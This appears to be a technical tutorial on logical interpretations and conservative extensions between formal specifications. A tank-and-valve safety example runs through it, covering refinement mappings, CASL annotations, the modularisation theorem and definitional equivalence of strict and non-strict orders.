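The pairs (Monday, 24) and (Tuesday, 0) are different, but both stand for the same midnight. The old requirement "the tank is hot at no more than one moment" uses equality: ∀s ∀t (Hot(s) ∧ Hot(t) → s = t). If we leave equality as it is, a tank that is hot only at that midnight violates the requirement, because two pairs stand for the one hot moment. We should translate s = t as "the same pair, or hour 24 of one day and hour 0 of the next".

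An interpretation may replace equality in this way, but the new relation must behave like equality: everything must be equal to itself, and no translated predicate may distinguish things that count as equal. In this example, we have to prove that the valve is open at (Monday, 24) exactly when it is open at (Tuesday, 0). If the records can disagree in the new model, the interpretation fails. Zayton notes that checking the basic predicates, including equality, is enough to cover all formulas built from them.

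An old sort may also split into several new ones. If the sort Valve becomes ReliefValve and DrainValve, the sentence "every valve has passed inspection" becomes "every relief valve has passed inspection and every drain valve has passed inspection". Omitting one of the new sorts makes an "every" requirement weaker, whereas omitting a domain restriction makes it stronger. A predicate of two valves needs four formulas, one for each combination of kinds. Albert Visser introduced such *piecewise* interpretations, and Zayton develops them for theories with many sorts.

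Zayton's main example uses pairs of pieces and a new equality at once. In an affine plane, the ordinary plane of school geometry, parallel lines do not meet. In a projective plane any two lines meet. We can interpret the projective plane in the affine one by adding "points at infinity", where railway tracks seem to meet:

- A projective point is either an ordinary point or an ordinary line, which stands for its direction. Two lines count as the same point at infinity if they are parallel.
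- A projective line is either an ordinary line or one extra line at infinity.
- A point at infinity lies on an ordinary line if that line has the right direction. All points at infinity, and no ordinary points, lie on the line at infinity.

The obligation "any two different lines meet" now has two cases. Two ordinary lines either cross at an ordinary point or are parallel and share a point at infinity. An ordinary line and the line at infinity meet at the point that stands for the ordinary line's direction. So the translated sentence is a theorem about the ordinary plane, even though the original sentence is false there.

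For all these interpretations, it is still enough to check the axioms. Zayton proves that a translation is an interpretation exactly when the target theory proves every translated axiom, the conditions on equality and that the domain is not empty. The proof follows the one for theory morphisms, except that, to form the reduct, we take the objects in the domain, combine the pieces and treat objects that count as equal as one.

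### Adding a definition to the target

Mossakowski and colleagues call a map from symbols to expressions a *derived signature morphism*. Tools that accept only symbol-to-symbol maps can still handle one if, as before, the engineers first define Hot in the new world model:

∀t (Hot(t) ↔ (TopHot(t) ∨ BottomHot(t))),

where ↔ means "exactly when". The enlarged theory is a *definitional extension*, meaning that it adds only new symbols, each with an explicit definition in terms of those already there.

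For Specware, Srinivas and Jüllig define an interpretation from A to B as two morphisms, one from A and one from B, into a third specification called A-as-B. The morphism from B must be a definitional extension. In their example, A describes total orders, B describes sequences, and A-as-B defines a total order as a sequence with no repeated element. They represent partial orders as graphs, which requires a domain restriction and also a new equality. The graphs must have no cycles, and two graphs count as the same order if a path leads from one point to another in the first exactly when it does in the second.

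The new symbol needs a definition, and an ordinary axiom may not be enough. Pavlovic and Smith (2003), in *Software Development by Refinement*, point out that each model of a specification extends to a model of its definitional extension in exactly one way. Suppose the engineers add Hot with only the axiom TopHot(t) → Hot(t). When only the bottom is hot, Hot may then be true or false, so the truth of Hot → Open may depend on an arbitrary choice. The definition does not have to be computable, but someone has to supply an algorithm before Specware can generate code. For example, Srinivas and Jüllig define "precedes" in a sequence using "there exists", which an algorithm has to replace.

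Mossakowski and colleagues find that this approach works in a wide range of logics, but in some it gives no way to translate sentences back into the original target signature. In first-order logic, we can do this by replacing each defined symbol with its definition. The paper compares two alternatives. One treats the map as a generalized substitution and requires it to translate both sentences and models, but there is no obvious way to chain such maps. The other adds a symbol for every possible term and formula to the target, so that an ordinary signature morphism can send Hot to the symbol for "TopHot or BottomHot". These maps can be chained and also translate sentences.

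Combining two translations of the same specification may still cause trouble. Suppose one team maps Hot to TopHot and another maps it to BottomHot, and a manager asks for a single system in which Hot has one meaning. For first-order logic, Mossakowski and colleagues combine such maps by adding an axiom that the two translations agree. Here the axiom is TopHot(t) ↔ BottomHot(t), which rules out every situation where the second sensor would be useful. The result is logically correct, but the teams should have discussed what Hot means before merging.

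Definitions may also work in only one direction. In another of the paper's examples, one database has a table of people with their gender and age, and another has separate tables for men and women with their dates of birth. We can define the tables for men and women from the genders, and the ages from the dates of birth and today's date. But we can't define a date of birth from an age, so a rule that depends on birthdays can't be translated exactly into the database that records ages.

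Martins, Madeira and Barbosa (2014), in *The Role of Logical Interpretations in Program Development*, also consider signature morphisms too rigid for much of software design, and they allow a single formula to be translated into a set of formulas. This helps, for example, when programmers split one operation into several smaller transactions. It can also connect different logics, such as propositional logic and the equations of Boolean algebra. Their "interpretations" must preserve all consequences and add none, which is a stricter requirement than logicians usually mean by the word.

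### When the new state does not determine the old one

With all the translations so far, the new state settles every old fact. That is not always possible. Suppose the old sensor tripped somewhere between 88 and 92 °C, and not always at the same temperature. At 90 °C Hot may be either true or false, so no formula about the new thermometer can define it. The most we can write is a relation between the old and new variables:

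(kelvin > 365.15 → Hot) ∧ (kelvin ≤ 361.15 → ¬Hot).

Programmers meet the same problem in *data refinement*, where they replace the variables of an abstract design with more concrete ones. In Event-B, a language for developing systems by refinement, such a relation is called a *gluing invariant*. There are two main obligations. First, every initial state of the new system must be related to some initial state of the old one. Second, whenever the new system takes a step from a state related to an old state, the old system must be able to take a step from that old state, or stay in it, so that the resulting states are again related.

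These obligations require only that *some* suitable old state exists, so they can weaken a safety specification. Suppose the old model lets Hot change freely, as long as the valve is open whenever Hot is true. If the new tank is at 90 °C with its valve shut, we can match it with an old state in which Hot is false. A new system that opens the valve only above 92 °C therefore passes, although the old sensor would sometimes have opened it at 89 °C.

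The engineers can cover every temperature at which the old sensor might have tripped by using an interpretation with a *parameter*, which Friedman and Visser also allow. They translate Hot(t) as kelvin(t) > p and require the result to hold for every p from 361.15 to 365.15. This gives kelvin(t) > 361.15 → Open(t), so the valve must open above 88 °C. This is usually the better choice for a safety specification, because the controller has no influence on when the old sensor would have tripped.

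### Refinement mappings

Specifications of programs and controllers often describe how a system changes over time, so a translation has to relate whole sequences of states. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, divide each state into a visible part, such as what is on a screen, and an internal part, such as a queue in memory. A specification gives the possible initial states, the allowed steps and a *supplementary property*, which usually requires certain things to happen eventually. The specification always allows *stuttering* steps, in which nothing changes.

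A lower-level specification S1 *implements* a higher-level one S2 if S2 allows every visible behaviour that S1 allows. To prove this, we can look for a *refinement mapping*, a function from the states of S1 to the states of S2 that meets four conditions:

1. It leaves the visible part of each state unchanged.
2. It sends initial states to initial states.
3. It sends each step of S1 to a step of S2 or to a stuttering step.
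4. It sends each complete behaviour of S1 to one that satisfies the supplementary property of S2.

The first three conditions concern only single states and steps, which makes them much easier to check than claims about whole behaviours.

The method assumes that both specifications have the same visible states. If they do not, someone has to first define how the states correspond. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a register that holds the integer −3 in one specification and the bits 1111100 in the other. These agree if a negative number is written by flipping every bit of the positive one, but in two's complement, which most computers now use, the same bits mean −4. The tank's temperature and valve position appear in the safety specification, so they are visible, and the engineers have to decide how to translate them before looking for a refinement mapping.

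A refinement mapping may not exist even if S1 implements S2. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) describes two specifications of a system that reads integers and outputs the average so far. If the inputs are 3 and −2, the outputs are 3 and 1/2. The first specification keeps the whole list of inputs, and the second keeps only their sum and count. We can compute the sum and count from the list, so there is a mapping from the first to the second. There is no mapping from the second to the first, because a sum of 1 from two inputs could come from 3 and −2 or from 0 and 1. To make one possible, we add a *history variable* to the second specification that records each input as it arrives. We can then define the mapping by taking the list from this variable.

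There may also be no mapping because S2 makes a choice earlier than S1. In one of Abadi and Lamport's examples, both systems display ten arbitrary values in turn, but S2 chooses all ten before displaying any, while S1 chooses each value as it displays it. The initial state of S1 therefore does not determine the initial state of S2. In this case we add a *prophecy variable* to S1 to predict its future choices.

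These auxiliary variables must leave the visible behaviour of S1 unchanged, because we prove that the enlarged specification implements S2 and want to conclude that S1 does too. Suppose someone adds a variable to the tank's controller that predicts that the tank will never get hot, and keeps only the behaviours in which the prediction comes true. It is then trivial to prove that the valve is open whenever the tank is hot, because the tank never gets hot in the remaining behaviours. Adding visible behaviours is less harmful, because a successful proof would still cover all the original ones, but a proof might fail because of something the real system never does.

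A history variable is safe because it only records what has happened. A prophecy variable guesses what will happen, so a correct guess must always exist. Abadi and Lamport describe a counter that may stop at any number or go on forever. If we add a variable that guesses, as a natural number, how many steps remain, no guess is correct for the run that never ends. The variable therefore removes that run, which in effect adds a requirement that the counter stop. To prevent this, Abadi and Lamport require each original state to have at least one possible guess and only finitely many.

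Their main theorem, published in a journal in 1991, concerns the opposite direction. If S1 implements S2, we can always add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to S1 so that a refinement mapping exists, provided that three conditions hold:

- S1 is *machine closed*: any finite run that its steps allow can continue into a complete behaviour that satisfies its supplementary property.
- S2 has *finite invisible nondeterminism*: for any finite part of a visible behaviour, there are only finitely many possible choices of the internal states.
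- S2 is *internally continuous*: if S2 forbids a complete behaviour, we can tell this from the visible part of the behaviour and some finite portion of its full states.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet for a pure safety specification, which only prohibits certain behaviors. Abadi and Lamport prove that such a specification is always internally continuous and can be written with finite invisible nondeterminism. Any S1 can also be rewritten in machine-closed form. So if the new system satisfies the old safety specification, a proof by refinement mapping exists, though it may still be hard to find.

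The original prophecy variables were hard to use, and Lamport and Merz report that they never managed to define one for a realistic example. Their simpler kind predicts which of several actions will come next. In one example, the system may discard an input without processing it. The variable predicts whether it will, and the mapping treats an input that the system will discard as if it had never arrived.

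Lamport and Merz also sketch a proof, based on earlier work by Hesselink, that suitable auxiliary variables exist whenever the language is expressive enough, even without the three conditions of 1991. But the proof puts an entire behaviour into a single prediction, and they admit that this defeats the purpose of refinement mappings, which is to let people reason about one step at a time.

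## How can one check that a translation adds nothing?

If a translation meets its proof obligations, every consequence of the old theory is still a consequence of the new one. But the new theory may imply more, even about things the old vocabulary could express. If the extra consequences come from the new safety specification, the engineers have tightened a requirement and may reject a controller that used to be acceptable. If they come from the new world model, the safety specification may have become too easy to satisfy. For example, if the model rules out hot tanks, any controller meets a requirement about hot tanks.

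Logicians call a translation *conservative* if it adds nothing in the old vocabulary. They define this in several ways, which do not always agree.

### Three definitions

Most definitions of conservativity are for extensions, where the new theory keeps all the old symbols and adds some. The tank's new theory is not an extension of the old one, because it drops Hot. Rabe (2024), in *A Logical Framework Perspective on Conservativity*, defines conservativity for any theory morphism σ from an old theory to a new one, and finds that this makes the definitions and proofs slightly easier:

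- σ is *syntactically conservative* if it has a *retraction*. This is a theory morphism r from the new theory back to the old one that undoes σ, so that translating an old symbol by σ and then by r returns the same symbol.
- σ is *conservative for models* if every model of the old theory is the reduct of some model of the new one.
- σ is *conservative for proofs* if every old sentence φ whose translation σ(φ) is provable in the new theory was already provable in the old one.

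The proof-theoretic definition of conservativity directly states that nothing is added, but it covers infinitely many sentences, so nobody can check them one by one. A retraction is a convenient certificate of conservativity because it is a single map, with finitely many proof obligations if the new theory has finitely many axioms.

Rabe's morphisms can send a symbol to an expression, so they cover readings such as "top or bottom". The round trip may then return Hot ∨ Hot instead of Hot. This is harmless, since it is enough for r to take every old sentence to a provably equivalent one.

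An extension has a retraction if it only adds symbols with definitions or symbols with no axioms. We can map a defined symbol to its definition, and a symbol with no axioms to anything of the right type, provided something of that type exists. Tarlecki, in *On the Fragility of Interpolation*, points out that in versions of first-order logic that allow empty sorts, adding symbols may not be conservative even without new axioms. For example, if a plant might have no valves, adding a constant V1 of type valve makes it a theorem that a valve exists.

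### Why a retraction is enough

A retraction r of σ guarantees the proof version of conservativity. Suppose σ(φ) is provable in the new theory. Since r is a theory morphism, r(σ(φ)) is provable in the old theory. This sentence is φ or equivalent to φ, so φ is provable in the old theory too.

The map r also guarantees the model version of conservativity, which requires every model M of the old theory to be the reduct along σ of some model of the new theory. Since r goes from the new theory to the old one, the reduct of M along r is a model of the new theory. Taking the reduct of that model along σ gives back M, because σ followed by r preserves the meaning of every old symbol.

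The model version implies the proof version if the logic is *sound* (every provable sentence is true in all models) and *complete* (every sentence that is true in all models is provable):

1. Suppose σ(φ) is provable in the new theory. By soundness, it is true in every model of that theory.
2. Take any old model M. It is the reduct of some new model M′, and σ(φ) is true in M′.
3. By the satisfaction condition, φ is true in M.
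4. M could have been any old model, so φ is provable in the old theory by completeness.

First-order logic is sound and complete. In *Modules in Transition*, Kutz and Mossakowski define the "proof" version by consequence instead of provability. With that definition, the satisfaction condition alone is enough.

The implications do not reverse. In one of Rabe's examples, the old theory has a function f from a sort A to a sort B that reaches every element of B. The new theory adds a function g from B to A with f(g(y)) = y, so g picks, for each y, one of the elements that f sends to y. This adds no new theorem about f, but there is no retraction because the old vocabulary has no expression that makes the choice. We can prove that every old model has such a g, but only with the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary choices at once. Rabe's slides print the equation as g(f(x))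 = x, which must be a slip, because that equation would add a new theorem that f sends different elements of A to different elements of B.

Rabe regards the retraction version as the strongest reasonable definition and the proof version as the weakest. If the proof version fails, the new theory proves a sentence in the old theory's language that the old theory does not prove, so the translation could hardly be called conservative.

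### The tank passes under all three readings

As before, the tank's old theory has the axioms Hot → HighPressure and Hot → Open. The new theory has TopHot → HighPressure, BottomHot → HighPressure and a translated specification. The map back sends both TopHot and BottomHot to Hot and leaves HighPressure and Open unchanged.

We first have to show that this is a theory morphism from the new theory to the old one. Both axioms of the new world model become Hot → HighPressure, which is an old axiom. The specifications also become old axioms, apart from a repeated word:

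| Reading | New specification | Mapped back | Hot after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| top or bottom | (TopHot ∨ BottomHot) → Open | (Hot ∨ Hot) → Open | Hot ∨ Hot |
| top only | TopHot → Open | Hot → Open | Hot |
| top and bottom | (TopHot ∧ BottomHot) → Open | (Hot ∧ Hot) → Open | Hot ∧ Hot |

The last column is always equivalent to Hot, so the map is a retraction for all three readings, and none of them adds anything. The models also show this. Any record that the old instruments might have made can be extended by having both new sensors copy the old sensor. The extended record satisfies the new theory, and its reduct is the original record.

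The map back merges the two sensors, so it would be a poor translation for any other purpose. It shows only that the new theory *allows* the top and bottom to be equally hot, without assuming that they always are. This is enough to reproduce every situation that the old theory allowed.

Each specification is exact relative to its own reading, so the check doesn't help the engineers choose a reading. "Top or bottom" is a stronger requirement than "top and bottom", but the old vocabulary could not separately describe the extra cases it covers, such as a tank that is hot only at the bottom.

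The check finds a tightened specification such as HighPressure → Open, which the map back leaves unchanged and the old theory doesn't prove. One failed map doesn't prove that the translation added something, since a different map might work. In this case no map can work, because the specification is already a sentence in the old theory's language.

### A world model in which the tank is never hot

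Now suppose the new world model has one more axiom, that neither part of the tank is ever hot:

¬TopHot ∧ ¬BottomHot.

All the obligations for "nothing lost" still hold, and they become easier to prove. Both (TopHot ∨ BottomHot) → HighPressure and the safety specification (TopHot ∨ BottomHot) → Open are vacuously true, because their left side is always false. The safety specification now follows from the world model alone, so even a controller that never opens the valve would satisfy it.

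Checking that the new theory has a model guards against contradictory axioms, but it doesn't catch this mistake either, because the theory has many models and the tank is cold in all of them.

The check for additions fails on the old sentence ¬Hot. The new theory proves its translation, ¬(TopHot ∨ BottomHot), but the old theory doesn't prove ¬Hot, because it has a model with a hot tank, high pressure and an open valve. This model is not the reduct of any new model. No retraction r exists, because r would have to send TopHot and BottomHot to formulas that are never true, and the round trip would then turn Hot into "false". The sentence ¬Hot also shows that the "top only" and "top and bottom" translations fail the check.

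Nobody would write this axiom on purpose, but other axioms can imply it. Suppose the new world model has a thermometer that reads at most 350 K, and the engineers correctly translate "above 90 °C" as kelvin(t) > 363.15. Each statement looks harmless by itself, but together they imply that the tank is never hot.

With a weaker axiom, whether the translation adds anything depends on how Hot is read. Suppose the new world model only rules out both parts being hot at once, with the axiom ¬(TopHot ∧ BottomHot). Sending both TopHot and BottomHot back to Hot no longer works, because it turns the axiom into ¬Hot. The readings "top or bottom" and "top only" still add nothing, because another retraction works for them, sending TopHot to Hot and BottomHot to "false". Under "top and bottom", the new axiom is exactly the translation of ¬Hot, and the specification is vacuous.

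The engineers should also check the world model without the safety specification. Suppose someone has put (TopHot ∨ BottomHot) → Open into the new *world model*, perhaps because the valve's manufacturer promises it. Comparing the old world model and specification together with the new pair shows nothing new, because the old specification already contained Hot → Open. But a requirement on the controller has become an assumption about the world, so any controller will now pass. Comparing only the world models reveals this, with Hot → Open as the witness.

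If the world models pass the check and the new specification is the exact translation of the old one, the combined theories also pass. In the model version of the check, this holds for the following reason. Because the world models pass, any model of the old world model in which the old specification is true is the reduct of some model of the new world model. By the satisfaction condition, the translated specification is true in that new model.

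A failed check does not always require a correction, because a new world model may be right to exclude something that the old one allowed. In that case, someone has to approve the addition instead of removing it.

### Conservative for proofs but not for models

For the tank, the three definitions give the same answer. Hutter (1999), in *Some Remarks on the Annotation %cons*, uses an example by Paulo Veloso to show how they can come apart. The old theory describes the natural numbers with only 0, the successor function s, which adds one, and the order <. It has six axioms:

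1. ∀y (y = 0 ∨ ∃x y = s(x))
2. ∀x ∀y (x < s(y) ↔ (x < y ∨ x = y))
3. ∀x ¬(x < 0)
4. ∀x ∀y (x < y ∨ x = y ∨ y < x)
5. ∀x ∀y (x < y → ¬(y < x))
6. ∀x ∀y ∀z ((x < y ∧ y < z) → x < z)

Hutter's text has → in the second axiom, but the example needs ↔. With →, a single number that is its own successor and not less than itself would satisfy all six axioms.

The new theory adds the function + with three axioms:

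- 0 + n = n
- s(m) + n = s(m + n)
- n < s(m) + n

The first two are the usual recursive definition of addition. The third would follow from them by induction, but neither theory has an induction axiom.

The extension is conservative for proofs because the old theory is complete, meaning that it proves either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ in its vocabulary. (Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't apply, since 0, s and < can express very little about numbers.) Suppose the new theory proved a sentence φ in the old vocabulary that the old theory did not. The old theory would then prove ¬φ, so the new theory would prove both φ and ¬φ and have no models. But the natural numbers with ordinary addition are a model of it.

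The extension is not conservative for models. One model of the old theory consists of the natural numbers followed by a copy of the integers. Every number in the copy is greater than every natural number and has a successor and a predecessor in the copy. All six axioms hold in this model. Hutter refers to Veloso for the proof that no addition is possible on it, but a short argument is enough.

Let c be any number in the copy, and suppose an addition satisfies the three axioms. Since c is a successor, c + c must be greater than c, so it lies some finite number of places after c. Say it is five places. Let b be the number five places before c. Going from b to c takes five steps, so by the second axiom the sum also goes up by five steps, from b + c to c + c. So b + c is c. But b is also a successor, so the third axiom requires b + c to be greater than c. The same contradiction arises for any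 other number of places.

Exactly the same sentences in the old vocabulary are true in this model and in the ordinary natural numbers, but the axioms for addition exclude this model. Hutter attributes the difference to the weakness of the logic.

Engineers who only need requirements written in the old language can ignore such a difference. It matters if they later move to a more expressive language, as in an example Kutz and Mossakowski take from Lutz and Wolter. An ontology states that every human eats something, that every plant grows in some area, and that everything vegetarian is healthy. Someone adds that every human eats some food, and that food which is a plant is vegetarian. In the description logic EL, which has "and" and "some" but not "only", nothing new follows in the old vocabulary. In the richer logic ALC, we can write "every human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian".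 This follows from the enlarged ontology but not from the original, although it uses only the original's words. An extension can therefore pass the proof version in one language and fail it in a richer one, even though the axioms are the same. This extension fails the model version even in EL, because that version doesn't depend on which sentences the language can express.

### CASL's annotations

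The designers of CASL let authors record what they intend an extension to do. An author writes a specification, then the word "then", an annotation and the additional text. The annotation does not change what the specification means, but it creates a proof obligation:

| Annotation | What the author has to prove |
|---|---|
| %implies | The addition has no new symbols, and its axioms follow from the text before it. |
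| %def | Every model of the earlier text extends to a model of the whole in exactly one way. |
| %cons | Every model of the earlier text extends to a model of the whole in at least one way. |

%def marks a definitional extension, and %cons marks an extension that is conservative for models. In a message on the *Second Bremen Proposal on an Annotation IMPLIES*, Michel Bidoit spelled out the two parts of the obligation for %implies. If the addition consists only of axioms, the obligations for %def, %cons and %implies are the same, because a model can then be extended only if it already satisfies the new axioms. In *Methodological Guidelines*, Roggenbach and Mossakowski (2002) proposed a fourth annotation, %mono, for extensions that are unique up to isomorphism. One of their examples adds the positive numbers as a new sort to the natural numbers.

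We can use these annotations on the tank if we turn the translation into an extension. Start with the old world model, and add TopHot and BottomHot together with the reading of Hot:

Hot ↔ (TopHot ∨ BottomHot).

This reading can be marked %cons, because any old model can be extended by giving both sensors the same value as Hot. It can't be marked %def, because when Hot is true, the top, the bottom or both may be hot, so an old model can be extended in several ways. The new axioms TopHot → HighPressure and BottomHot → HighPressure can be added under %implies, because they follow from the reading and the old axiom Hot → HighPressure. Under the "top and bottom" reading they don't follow, since a tank that is hot only at the top doesn't count as hot. They would then have to go into the part marked %cons, where they hold if both sensors have the same value as Hot.

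According to CoFI's *Rôle of conservative extension* (1997), a conservative extension is meant to protect the earlier part. For example, someone who specifies lists with a function that counts their elements has to import the natural numbers, but normally doesn't mean to change them. CoFI advises against using a conservative extension for a refinement, which is meant to restrict the earlier models. HighPressure → Open is such a restriction. If the engineers want it, they should add it without %cons, so that nobody mistakes it for part of the translation.

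Hutter at first expected the proof version to be easier for tools to support, but while writing the note came to prefer the model version, mainly because it does not depend on the underlying logic. This matters for CASL because its users translate their specifications into several logics. Hutter knew of no uniform method for proving either version. CoFI's *Syntactical Schemes for Conservative and Definitional Extensions* (1999) explains that conservativity is undecidable in general, although certain fixed forms of definition guarantee it.

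### When specifications are combined

Other people may already have built on the old world model, and their work has to move to the new vocabulary too. Suppose another team has added a warning light that is on whenever the tank is hot, and only when the pressure is high:

Hot → Warning
Warning → HighPressure.

This extension is conservative over the old world model because we can map Warning back to Hot. After the sensors change, we read Hot as "top or bottom", so the extension's first axiom becomes (TopHot ∨ BottomHot) → Warning. We want to know, without redoing the proof, that the translated extension adds nothing to the new world model.

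For first-order logic, the *modularisation theorem* guarantees that if an extension of the old theory is conservative for proofs, and we have an interpretation of the old theory in a new one, then the translated extension is conservative over the new theory. Veloso and Maibaum (1995) prove the theorem in *On the Modularization Theorem for logical specifications*, as do Poubel and Veloso in *Sobre o Teorema da Modularização*.

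The proof by Poubel and Veloso relies on *Craig interpolation*. Craig's theorem is that if a sentence φ implies a sentence ψ, there is a sentence χ, called an *interpolant*, that uses only symbols common to both, such that φ implies χ and χ implies ψ. For example, the two axioms about the warning light imply

(HighPressure → Open) → (Hot → Open).

The common symbols are Hot and HighPressure, and the interpolant is Hot → HighPressure. The interpolant keeps everything this conclusion needs from the statements about the light, without mentioning the light itself.

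The theorem now follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the new world model and the translated extension together imply a sentence ψ that doesn't mention the light.
2. By interpolation, there are sentences in the shared vocabulary that follow from the translated extension and that, together with the new world model, imply ψ. The shared vocabulary consists of translated old symbols, so these sentences are translations of old ones.
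3. The old sentences follow from the original extension. It is conservative, so they already follow from the old world model.
4. An interpretation preserves theorems, so their translations follow from the new world model. Therefore ψ follows from the new world model alone.

Step 3 is simple if the translation maps different symbols to different symbols. If it merges some of them, Poubel and Veloso first merge those symbols in both the old theory and its extension, then prove that the merged extension is still conservative. Their translations map symbols to symbols, so "top or bottom" again needs a definition of Hot in the new world model.

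Poubel and Veloso use the theorem to chain implementations. In their definition, implementing a specification A in a more concrete specification C means extending C conservatively with whatever symbols are needed and interpreting A in the result. If A is implemented in B and B in C, chaining the two requires moving the extension of B over to C, and the theorem ensures that it remains conservative there. The theorem also applies to specifications with parameters. A specification of stacks of arbitrary data adds nothing about the data, so a stack of natural numbers adds nothing to arithmetic. Maibaum (1997), in *Conservative extensions, interpretations between theories and all that!*, describes such properties as "laws" of specification and gives the role of interpolation in chaining implementations as an example.

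In a logic without interpolation, the theorem can fail. Dimitrakos and Maibaum (2000), in *On a generalized modularization theorem*, show that, for any particular way of combining specifications, the proof version survives exactly when the necessary interpolants exist. Kutz and Mossakowski give a counterexample to interpolation in ALCO, a description logic that can name individuals but cannot count. We can adapt it to a plant with several tanks:

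- The shared specification requires every tank to have a pipe to some tank.
- One team adds colours: every tank has a pipe to a red tank and a pipe to a tank that is not red. Every tank therefore has pipes to at least two tanks. But the logic can't express "at least two", so nothing new follows in the shared vocabulary.
- A second team adds a name, A, for one of the tanks, and a predicate Inspected.

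Combining the two additions has a new consequence for the second team: if a tank has pipes only to tanks that are inspected or are A, at least one of those tanks is inspected. Before the combination, the tank's only pipe might have led to A, which nobody had inspected. The interpolant would have to be "every tank has pipes to at least two tanks". In full first-order logic we can write that sentence, so the first team's addition fails the proof version even before anyone combines the additions.

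The model version is preserved in more logics because it needs only *amalgamation*, which means that two models that agree on the shared vocabulary can be joined into one. This is enough because any model of the new world model has a reduct that is a model of the old one, and we can extend that reduct with a warning light. The extended model agrees with the original model on the old vocabulary, so we can join them. Kutz and Mossakowski list ALCO and the quantified modal logic QS5 among the logics that have amalgamation but lack the required form of interpolation. This is a practical argument for the model version, although they expect it to be harder to decide in general.

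A retraction is the most robust certificate. Rabe proves that it is preserved whenever we move an extension along a translation in this way, and calls the proof version "much more brittle". In the warning light example, we translate the old retraction along with everything else, so it now maps Warning to TopHot ∨ BottomHot instead of Hot.

None of this protects two teams that choose the same name. Suppose one team defines Warning ↔ Hot and another defines Warning ↔ HighPressure. Each extension is conservative, and each even has a retraction. If someone pastes both into one file, together they imply HighPressure → Hot, so a cold tank can no longer be at high pressure. The modularisation theorem does not cover this case, because it treats the two Warnings as different symbols unless they belong to the shared specification. Whoever combines the files has to rename one Warning first.

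## When do two specifications say the same thing?

The checks so far run in one direction, from an old specification to a new one. Two teams that have separately specified the same plant usually want to know whether either specification could replace the other. Logicians have several standards for this, and a pair of theories can meet one and fail another.

### Four standards

Friend, Khaled and colleagues (2018), in *Distances Between Formal Theories*, call an interpretation *faithful* if a sentence is a theorem of the source exactly when its translation is a theorem of the target. This is conservativity again, applied to an interpretation. If we require it in both directions, we get the second of these standards, which run from weakest to strongest:

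| Standard | What someone has to show | What the two theories then share |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual interpretability | Each theory has an interpretation in the other. | Both are consistent, or neither is. |
| Mutual faithful interpretability | Each theory has a faithful interpretation in the other. | If an algorithm can decide the theorems of one, an algorithm can decide those of the other. |
| Bi-interpretability | Translating there and back turns every model into a copy of itself, and a formula matches each element with its copy. | Both have a finite list of axioms, or neither does. Matching models have the same group of symmetries. |
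| Definitional equivalence | Translating there and back returns every model unchanged. | They have equally many models of each finite size, and symmetries move the same elements in the same way. |

The last two standards involve a round trip: we start with a model of the first theory, use one interpretation to build a model of the second, and use the other interpretation to turn that back into a model of the first. Definitional equivalence requires the final model to be the original one. Bi-interpretability allows it to have different elements, as long as it has the same structure and the theory itself can describe how the two models match. Friedman and Visser also list two intermediate standards, under which the final model only has to have the same structure as the original, or only has to satisfy the same sentences.

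We used a retraction to show that a translation adds nothing. A retraction is half of a definitional equivalence, because it requires only the round trip that starts from the old theory. For the tank, the other round trip fails. It takes TopHot to Hot and then, if Hot means "top or bottom", to TopHot ∨ BottomHot, which is not equivalent to TopHot.

Even when two theories are definitionally equivalent, one may have a computable model while the other has none. Friedman and Visser cite *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem* (2022) for this fact. A model is *computable* if its elements are natural numbers and an algorithm can evaluate its functions and predicates.

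### Strict and non-strict orders

Partial orders come in two versions. The non-strict version uses ≤ and has the axioms of reflexivity, transitivity and antisymmetry. The strict version uses < and has two axioms:

- Irreflexivity: ∀x ¬(x < x)
- Transitivity: ∀x ∀y ∀z ((x < y ∧ y < z) → x < z)

We can define each symbol in terms of the other:

x ≤ y becomes x < y ∨ x = y
x < y becomes x ≤ y ∧ ¬(x = y)

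We first have to show that both translations are interpretations. Under the first definition, reflexivity becomes x < x ∨ x = x, which is true because x = x. For transitivity, if either step is an equality, the other step gives the conclusion, and if both are strict, the conclusion follows because < is transitive. For antisymmetry, suppose x ≤ y and y ≤ x but x ≠ y. Then x < y and y < x, so x < x by transitivity, which contradicts irreflexivity.

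In the other direction, irreflexivity becomes ¬(x ≤ x ∧ ¬(x = x)), which is true because x = x. For transitivity, assume x ≤ y and y ≤ z, with x ≠ y and y ≠ z. Then x ≤ z by the transitivity of ≤. If x = z, then x ≤ y and y ≤ x, so x = y by antisymmetry, which contradicts x ≠ y.

Now for the round trips. It is enough to check the basic predicates, because the translations leave the logical symbols alone.

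- x < y becomes x ≤ y ∧ ¬(x = y), and then (x < y ∨ x = y) ∧ ¬(x = y). This simplifies to x < y ∧ ¬(x = y). By irreflexivity, x < y already implies that x and y differ, so we are back at x < y.
- x ≤ y becomes x < y ∨ x = y, and then (x ≤ y ∧ ¬(x = y)) ∨ x = y. This simplifies to x ≤ y ∨ x = y. By reflexivity, x = y already implies x ≤ y, so we are back at x ≤ y.

The two theories are therefore definitionally equivalent. *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem* instead defines two theories with no symbols in common as definitionally equivalent if some third theory is a definitional extension of both. Here the third theory has both < and ≤, and we get it by adding the definition of ≤ to the strict axioms or the definition of < to the non-strict axioms.

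### A quick way to refute equivalence

If one attempt at a round trip fails, other definitions might still work. To show that none do, we can count models. A definitional equivalence turns each model of one theory into a model of the other with the same elements, and the reverse translation recovers the original model. The two theories must therefore have equally many models on any given set of elements.

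A theory with one predicate P and no axioms is not definitionally equivalent to a theory with two predicates P and Q and no axioms. On a single element, the first theory has two models, because P is either true or false, and the second has four. Definitionally equivalent theories would have the same number. If we add the axiom Q ↔ P to the second theory, it also has two models, and the theories are equivalent because the axiom defines Q in terms of P.

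The test also shows that antisymmetry matters in the previous example. Suppose one team compares tanks by "at least as hot as", which lets two different tanks tie. This relation is reflexive and transitive but not antisymmetric. There are four such relations on two tanks: neither tank is at least as hot as the other, only the first is, only the second is, or both are. Strict orders leave out the tie, so there are only three. A team that records only "hotter than" as a strict order can't recover which tanks tie.

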